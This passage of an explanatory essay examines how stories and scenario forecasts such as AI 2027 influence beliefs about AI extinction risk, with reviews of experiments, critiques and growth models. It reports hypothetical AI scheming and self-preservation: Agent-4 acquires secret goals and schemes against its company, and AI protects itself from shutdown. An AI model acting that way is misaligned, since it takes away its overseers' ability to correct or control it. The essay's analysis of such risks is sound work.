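The most likely explanation is that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. The personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story among participants who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among the others. Ashkinaze and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because they did not control how settled participants' opinions were.

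Absorption mattered less than one would expect from the theory. The personal stories changed attitudes mainly by making the issue feel relevant. Once the researchers allowed for how relevant the issue felt, writers were no more absorbed than people who had read the expert's story. But the researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at about the same time, so they cannot be sure which caused which.

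Vivid detail also had drawbacks. The 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints from participants. Someone in the other experiment found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". About 13% of the complaints about the science-funding stories came from people who had focused on their own predicament instead of the policy.

Every group in these experiments read or wrote a story, so the results do not show that stories persuade better than arguments. The stories in the first experiment also differed in subject, since the expert's was about a girl whose cancer was cured and the personal ones were about delayed care. If the results carry over to AI, a personal story about an intelligence explosion would mostly affect people who had thought little about the subject.

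Such a story might be hard to write. Most people can imagine their bank card not working, but it is less obvious how extinction would first affect their daily lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) count this lack of personal connection among the reasons warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They work for campaign and policy groups, so they have an interest in finding a better message, but also some experience of messages that fail.

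### Newcomers and experts

Reading about AI just once can change what people say about it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read a packet of articles. Most received neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, in one of two wordings. One version said nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on readers' views.

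Another 97 of the participants read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, and their views shifted substantially. The packet combined alarming claims, arguments and comparisons with nuclear weapons, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed readers' views. The results suggest that, over a single sitting, what a text claims about AI matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms. However, Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" goes much further than "think" in describing AI in human terms, and might have more effect.

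Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Over about an hour, Soares, who co-wrote the book, summarised its case, Kestin put counter-arguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparably bad rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. However, 54 of the 89 stayed in the same band, and the average rose by only about six percentage points.

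The people who changed their estimates were mostly newcomers to the subject. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

The study had no comparison group, and one of its authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, even in an anonymous poll.

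In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) showed specialists a vivid story. Field invited 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters: some saw future AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people could always switch off, while others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would come to protect itself.

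The first group knew less about AI safety. Field asked, for example, about instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of this idea. But in the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least the other 37% had heard of it.

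Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. But the correlation between knowing this concept and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

Field then assigned the participants at random to read one of four texts and asked about their beliefs again:

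- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who summarises the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional story about the near future
- a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention extinction, as a baseline

Participants' concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. Participants liked Russell's text best. Asked what was wrong with their text, one wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another compared the reasoning to Kurzweil's.

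Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a difference between two texts would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, that is a full point on Field's five-point scale, a remarkably large effect for a five-minute reading. Field's study would probably miss an effect as large as the As-If Machine's 0.54 on satellite policy. To detect an effect of 0.16 reliably, Field would have needed about 600 readers for each text.

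Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but the survey is still too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Field thinks the small shifts support the idea that experts have robust worldviews, but they might also appear if Aschenbrenner's story had a moderate effect that the survey missed.

People already familiar with the subject changed their views less than newcomers did, both at Harvard and in the science-funding experiment. Stories could still influence experts. A researcher who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 may have changed her mind then, so hearing the same case again would have little further effect.

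### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics accept that extinction stories are persuasive but complain that they make people worry about the wrong thing. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books had "wonderful stories" that made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that it was not necessarily the greatest risk.

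Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, turn this complaint into a theory. The sociologist Max Weber called leaders charismatic when people treated them as having superhuman or exceptional powers, and Agar and Vilaça extend the idea to threats. They draw a comparison with conservation, where people care a great deal about the charismatic Siberian tiger and much less about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Similarly, Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, is famous, while climate change seems to many people in rich countries to be mostly bad weather. Agar and Vilaça combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so if they worry more about Skynet, they have less worry left for climate change or the next pandemic.

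They also distinguish between two kinds of causes that may make people worry more about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that the climate is warming faster than expected. An extrinsic cause, such as a well-made film, changes how much people worry without giving them any evidence. Anyone whose opinion of AI has recently changed can use this distinction to examine why. The break-in at Hugging Face was an intrinsic cause for more worry about controlling AI agents, while a frightening retelling of it is extrinsic because it adds no evidence.

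But Agar and Vilaça do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they cannot show that people worry about it too much. An extrinsic cause can also push people in the right direction. They acknowledge this with the example of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about a sudden ice age. Climate scientists do not take the film seriously, but it made the public more interested in a real danger.

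Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the theory in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

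The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

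In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of significant (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the larger third experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which was not significant. The drop was therefore probably a fluke, although the third experiment did not repeat the second exactly, since people rated several statements each instead of one.

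This is good evidence against a simple version of the finite pool, in which a few minutes of worry about extinction immediately displaces worry about bias. It is much weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because front pages and committee meetings have limited room even if a reader can worry about two things at once. A committee that discusses superintelligence all afternoon has no time left that day for facial recognition. The key comparisons were also between different dangers of AI, while Agar and Vilaça are mainly concerned about climate change. Finally, participants read headlines, which are too short for anyone to become absorbed in a story.

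### Forecasters who would not budge

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt to resolve a disagreement about AI, using arguments instead of stories. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. This one followed a larger tournament the previous year and ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two specialists. The concerned group consisted of specialists.

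The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%. Neither group moved far towards the other after weeks of reading and discussion.

The experiment was a hard test of whether arguments change minds, so it doesn't show that they cannot. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that if you choose the most sceptical forecasters and the most worried experts, you should expect them not to change their minds. To move from a 0.12% chance (odds of about 1 to 830) to 20% (1 to 4), a sceptic would also need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe was coming as if it was not. Very few arguments about the future are that strong, and people who had followed the debate had probably heard the best ones already.

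The two sides were also closer than the figures suggest. One of the sceptics wrote in the same comments that his group broadly saw AI risk as a serious and neglected problem, and that "even a 0.1% to 1% risk is frighteningly high". Some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might become so dangerous, the question an intelligence explosion would affect most.

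Arguments can change minds on other subjects. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. When the system offered only relevant facts and counter-arguments, without being told to persuade, their belief fell by 11.6 points on average, or more than half a standard deviation. Belief fell about as much when the system tried to persuade them, but much less when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

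The contrast may arise because people who believe a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were faked, may never have heard the good answers to their objections. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the forecasters could not settle their dispute this way and had to decide what to compare one with. People who think of AI as a tool will compare it with earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, while people who think of it as an agent may compare it with a more capable species, and humans have wiped out many less capable ones.

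Films and novels might influence which comparison first comes to mind when someone hears an argument about AI years later. An experiment that compares people's answers an hour apart could not detect this influence.

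## Does a detailed scenario such as AI 2027 make a better forecast?

Some forecasters write their predictions as stories, called scenario forecasts, which give a dated sequence of events instead of a probability for one outcome. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, which describes an intelligence explosion almost month by month. This detail makes a forecast easier to check and can reveal problems that a percentage alone would not. It also makes the whole story less likely to come true, although readers often think a detailed story is more likely.

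AI 2027 has five authors, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### The plot and the models behind it

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario expresses the speed-up as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

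| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together write as much code as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster because other bottlenecks remain. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it has acquired goals of its own and is willing to scheme against the company.

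The executives and officials in charge then must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI kills almost everyone a few years later. In the "slowdown" ending, they replace it with systems they can supervise, and humanity survives, though a small group of people holds enormous power. The authors finished the race ending first, and wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

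AI 2027 explains its dates in separate research supplements. One of these, the timelines forecast, estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. It relies heavily on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. The forecasters extended the trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, and in a second version they added time for the differences between METR's tests and real work.

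The takeoff forecast estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone, then adjusts for the help they would get from AI. For example, if people alone would need ten months, a steady multiplier of ten would cut this to one month.

AI 2027 says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then it mostly extends existing trends. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within a year. The scenario says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A chapter heading such as "September 2027" doesn't show how wide that range is.

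### A best guess in a novelist's prose

In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team had tried to work out what would actually happen. They wrote one period at a time, held war games when they reached the strangest parts of 2027, and collected comments from more than a hundred people. Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining. The team joked on its website that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

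If this account is right, Alexander changed only the prose and not the events, so his rewriting didn't affect the forecast's accuracy. It may still have made the forecast more persuasive. The day after the release, The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the scenario both detailed and fictional. "Fictional" fairly describes the form, but it doesn't show how much work went into the guesses. Kokotajlo estimated that five people had spent more than half a year on them.

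### Why each added detail lowers the odds

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People easily break this rule, called the conjunction rule, when the second event seems to explain the first. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it, but it was also one more thing that had to happen. The AI researchers who thought extinction more likely when the question named a cause had made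 a similar mistake.

Many small uncertainties together make a scenario less likely than most people expect. Suppose a plot has ten steps, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole plot is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With twenty steps it falls to 12%. *AI 2027* contains far more than twenty steps, and many of them are much less certain than 90%.

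Kokotajlo accepts this, and told Sun that the probability "of literally this scenario happening is extremely small". In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland similarly said that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that working through a specific one can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

The outcome of a scenario can be much more likely than the particular events that lead to it. Suppose that an intelligence explosion could begin in one of five places: at an American company, at a Chinese one, in a government project, in an alliance of former rivals or among open-source developers. If each has an 8% chance of being first, and only one can be first, the chance of an explosion is 40%. Proving that the American route is impossible would lower that chance by only 8 percentage points, and perhaps less, because another developer might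 then get there instead.

One detail of *AI 2027*, for example, proved wrong before publication. Kokotajlo recalled that in an early draft California's bill SB 1047 became law. The bill was vetoed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation of AI but keeps the rest of the plot.

This reply still requires somebody to estimate the other routes, and a reader of one story has been shown only one. The routes may also share a step. If every route requires an AI that can take over programming, and the chance of such an AI by a given date is 25%, then the chance of an explosion by that date can't be higher than 25%, however many routes there are. Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on the superhuman coder, so an error in forecasting that milestone would affect both.

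### Critics and corrections

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, by its authors' count. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

Gary Marcus complained that the vivid details in AI 2027 made its future feel plausible without any indication of how probable each step was. The supplements give a range of dates for the main technical milestones. But the story itself gives no probability for the theft of Agent-2, for example, which the arms race in the later chapters partly depends on.

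The critic titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code of the timelines forecast. The forecasters had given roughly 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. At a constant rate, ten doublings would take 45 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours, about six working weeks. When each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, an infinite number of doublings fits into the same 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. As titotal pointed out, the date would be the same even for an AI that could initially do only a nanosecond's worth of work.

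As titotal conceded, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But the forecasters then needed strong reasons to choose this curve, and titotal found their reasons weak. METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. A graph on the website that seemed to show the model's prediction also had not come from the model.

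Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and corrected several of them. In July 2025 they announced changes that made the model's median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, and in December they replaced the graph. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged their critics to build a better model. titotal declined, and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty instead of relying on any such forecast. That advice is sensible where such plans exist, but some choices, such as whether to spend five years training safety researchers, depend on how much time is left. Anyone making them relies on an estimate, whether or not they write it down.

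titotal also doubted that progress would be smooth, since it might stall, restart and stall again. This matters more for a long chain of events than for a single prediction. If a new chip factory opens a year late, everything that depends on it may be late too, but if it opens a year early, the company may still have to wait for electricity. Stories in which everything arrives on time will therefore tend to run ahead of events. Lifland had allowed for some of this. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030, because he expected it to have missed things.

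The title caused a simpler problem. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their *modal* year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can be far apart. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 12% to the years before 2027, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 9% to 2029 and 7% to 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 85% chance that it will be some other year, and her median is 2030.

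Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Alexander's blog post announcing the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The subtitle was more accurate than the title but much harder to remember. Anyone who knew only the title could reasonably have thought that 2027 was the prediction, and may decide in January 2028 that it was simply wrong.

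### What a scenario is good for

Writing a scenario forces the writer to ask what happens next, and the answers can be surprising. While working on an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that companies a few months behind the leader would have a new reason to demand safety rules, because the rules would slow the leader down. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals do this in July 2027.

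A better example comes from a war game in which some players asked their AI systems to design a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then submit to daily questioning about whether they were breaking a treaty, which made it possible to agree on one. But the president also used it to test the loyalty of his own officials. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. An expert who had only estimated the probability of a treaty might never have thought about lie detectors. A diplomat could now consider how to use them and who should be allowed to, even if she thinks the game is absurd.

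Scenario exercises such as AI 2027 are valuable even if the story never comes true, much as a fire drill is useful even if no fire starts where the drill assumes. AI 2027 compares itself to the American military's war games over Taiwan. Because the value of an exercise doesn't depend on the event happening, a good exercise is not evidence that the event is likely.

Scenarios also make gaps in other people's plans easier to see. Kokotajlo was disappointed that Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" gave dates but said little about how anyone would make the AI safe or who would control it. He similarly complained that "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's essay on a good future, had no dates and assumed somebody would solve the alignment problem. He especially wanted optimists to write scenarios that answered these questions. Two people with rival scenarios can also look for the first date on which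 their stories differ and learn by then which of them was wrong.

AI 2027 cites Kokotajlo's previous scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", as evidence that the method works. Writing in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he anticipated AI systems that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This was impressive, but AI 2027 gives a selective list of his successes and says that he also got many things wrong. Selection matters in another way, because if several people had published scenarios in 2021, the public would mostly remember the one that came closest. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have done as well.

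He answers the charge of false certainty by saying that people should write many scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possible futures rather than one path. When the team held a contest for alternatives, it received about 15 entries, most of them poor. In July 2026 the team published "AI 2040: Plan A", which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, but it describes what the team wants to happen rather than what it expects. Most people who have read only one detailed scenario about AI have probably read *AI 2027*, which cannot by itself show them how varied the alternatives are.

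Kokotajlo also told Sun that he worries companies will use the scenario to raise money or to justify cutting corners because of China, although he thinks they would have found another excuse without it.

### How it has fared

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

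| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The figure of 65% depends on several choices. The authors grouped their predictions by subject and averaged the groups. Taken individually, the 15 predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred groups because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought was less informative about AI's abilities. That is a good reason, and grouping lowered their score. The grade for time horizons also depends on the baseline. They had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the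 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph.

AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when it was published. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the trial had not yet come out when the team made its estimate. By the end of 2025, the team thought AI was speeding up research about as much as they had originally estimated for the beginning of that year.

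Some of the scenario's correct qualitative predictions were easy to make. It describes companies training a model to follow a written specification, which its authors admit was already happening when they published. They were less sure whether they had been right to predict that chatbots would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the authors could not decide how far its users had provoked it.

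The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. It put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used 75% as a working figure. The increase does not by itself show that AI had sped up, because the project had changed the list of predictions. It had removed older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been a clear miss, and the computing figures for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. However, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already reported that AI was improving at programming faster than the project had expected. By 24 November the project had posted no further grading.

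The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did badly. In the story, the Chinese government nationalises AI research and sends most new chips to one enormous site. The authors thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. They did better on the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which they had forecast at about six months and now measured at about seven. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they thought AI had plainly become more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. They may be right, but forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing the result can more easily make a wrong forecast look right.

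The authors have been open about their errors and published a spreadsheet of their grades. They have also moved their dates in both directions, later during 2025 and earlier in spring 2026, as one would expect of people who respond to evidence. But they chose the measures, estimated some of the results themselves and decided how to average them. An outside grader who had fixed the rules in April 2025 would have been more convincing.

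A pace score also leaves out the most important part of the forecast, because it measures how fast the world is moving along the story's path and assumes that the world is on that path. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends trends, and someone who expected the same trends to continue without an explosion would have made many of the same predictions. Even a perfect score for 2025 would therefore be little evidence of whether the multiplier will rise from 3 to 50 during nine months of some later year. The events that matter most in the story, Agent-4's secret goals and the decision about what to do with it, cannot be scored for pace. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

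Since August, the forecasts have described what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. This condition makes them clearer, but harder to check if a government does intervene.

At least one sceptic has made a rival prediction that would distinguish an explosion from a steady trend. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which calls the scenario "way off", predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what "meaningfully" means. Even then, if the prediction came true, it would count more against the scenario's dates than against Lifland, who had expected a superhuman coder in about 2030.

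## How should a forecast of explosive change be judged apart from its story?

A reader can misjudge a forecast of an intelligence explosion by accepting it because the story is gripping or rejecting it because it sounds like science fiction. Patrick Wood, an editor, came close to the first mistake in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, where he introduced a report on the pace of AI development. He noted that the report uses the word "acceleration" 153 times, and he shortened his own estimate of how long AI's abilities take to double. The count reflects the report's subject, and it might have been much the same if the report had concluded that nothing was accelerating. Wood also found the reasoning sound, which is a better reason to accept the forecast.

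Michael I. Jordan's description of superintelligence as "a science-fiction term" invites the opposite mistake of dismissing a forecast because of its association with fiction, which is a version of the genetic fallacy. Novelists have written about both Moon landings and time travel, and readers needed physics to judge which to expect.

### What a story is worth as evidence

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a story should change someone's belief in a forecast. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the forecast were true than if it were false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion in her lifetime, and then hears a story about one. If an explosion were coming, people would very likely be telling the story, so she puts the probability of that at 90%. But hope, fear, friendship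 and money would help to keep the story going even if no explosion were coming, so she puts the probability in that case at 60%.

The woman's 10% estimate means that an explosion is coming in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose people tell the story in 90 of those 100 worlds and in 540 of the other 900. She must be in one of the 630 worlds with the story, and an explosion is coming in 90 of them. Her estimate should therefore rise from 10% to about 14%.

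Measurements can justify a much larger change. If she learns of independent measurements that are five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, the same 10% should rise to 36%.

She will go badly wrong if she counts the story more than once. Even if all five speakers had read the same book, treating their tellings as independent evidence would raise her estimate to 46%, further than the measurements did. The objection that a forecast sounds like science fiction is weak for a similar reason. If 90% of true forecasts of radical technology sound like science fiction, and 95% of false ones do, noticing the resemblance should lower her estimate only from 10% to 9.5%.

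Bayes' theorem does not supply her starting probability. A man who starts at 0.1% and accepts the same measurements will finish at about 0.5%, so they can disagree about whether to worry even if they agree about all the evidence.

### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, starts from a low figure. He argues that the hypothesis is extraordinary, by which he means that it has a low prior probability, and that its advocates need correspondingly strong evidence. Machine intelligence would have to keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines exceeded people by as much as people exceed mice. He gives four more reasons for doubting that this will happen:

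- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can do nothing about the last tenth, the whole will never run more than ten times as fast.
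- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Abilities grow more slowly than the resources behind them. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the growth premise in 2010 with the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so each machine can design a successor that improves on it by at least as much as it improved on its own designer. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

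Thorstad answers that Turing worked when the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. His success shows that returns were high at one moment, which sceptics don't deny, but it doesn't show that returns stay high through repeated improvements. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. In Thorstad's view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate his thesis in terms of design ability alone, but Turing's computers arguably could not design anything.

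Thorstad has the stronger argument in this exchange, since one man's career is very little evidence about a process with many rounds. But refuting an argument for an explosion leaves the probability of one roughly where it was before anyone made the argument. His own case also risks counting the same evidence twice. Someone might set a low prior because fast growth usually ends, and then lower it further because bottlenecks and physical limits usually end it.

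Courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. No such rule applies to belief, which should depend only on a starting probability and the evidence. An official who makes no preparations because the advocates haven't proved their case is also relying on a forecast, that growth will slow down in time. She may be right, but she needs reasons, and Thorstad's are worth considering.

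The objections are stronger against some forecasts than others. Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of advances compressed into months, which requires much less growth than the leap from mouse to human. A reader could accept Thorstad's conclusion about godlike machines and still expect a few very disruptive years.

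### Why the early years look alike

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how falling research productivity and an explosion can go together. He starts from a standard economic model in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. If AI does the research, the supply of research labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Better AI therefore brings more labour as well as harder problems. With computing power held constant, the model reduces to one equation:

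dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Here A is the efficiency of the AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k sets the initial pace. The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling them doubles the output, and lower if they get in each other's way. The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then p is 1.2 and progress accelerates towards an explosion. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8, and AI keeps improving but more slowly than an exponential. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's drug and semiconductor figures cannot settle the matter until someone estimates both numbers for AI. (The exponent p is a different quantity from Chan and colleagues' *r*, though both have their turning point at 1.)

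The first few years of data are little help in estimating p. The table shows three versions of the equation, all with k = 0.1 and starting from A = 1.

| Exponent | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| p = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| p = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | infinite |

After one year the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 1%, and no test of AI is that precise. After five years a careful observer might be able to tell the third curve from the others, but only if the equation holds throughout and nothing else has changed. On that curve, A reaches 10 after nine years and 100 about five weeks before the end of the tenth year. A sceptic, a believer in steady exponential growth and a believer in an explosion could all have cited the same early data as support.

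Ord, like Chan and colleagues, does not take the infinite result literally. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at a fixed date. For example, if the rate of improvement is A multiplied by the logarithm of A, then A grows as an exponential of an exponential but is always finite.

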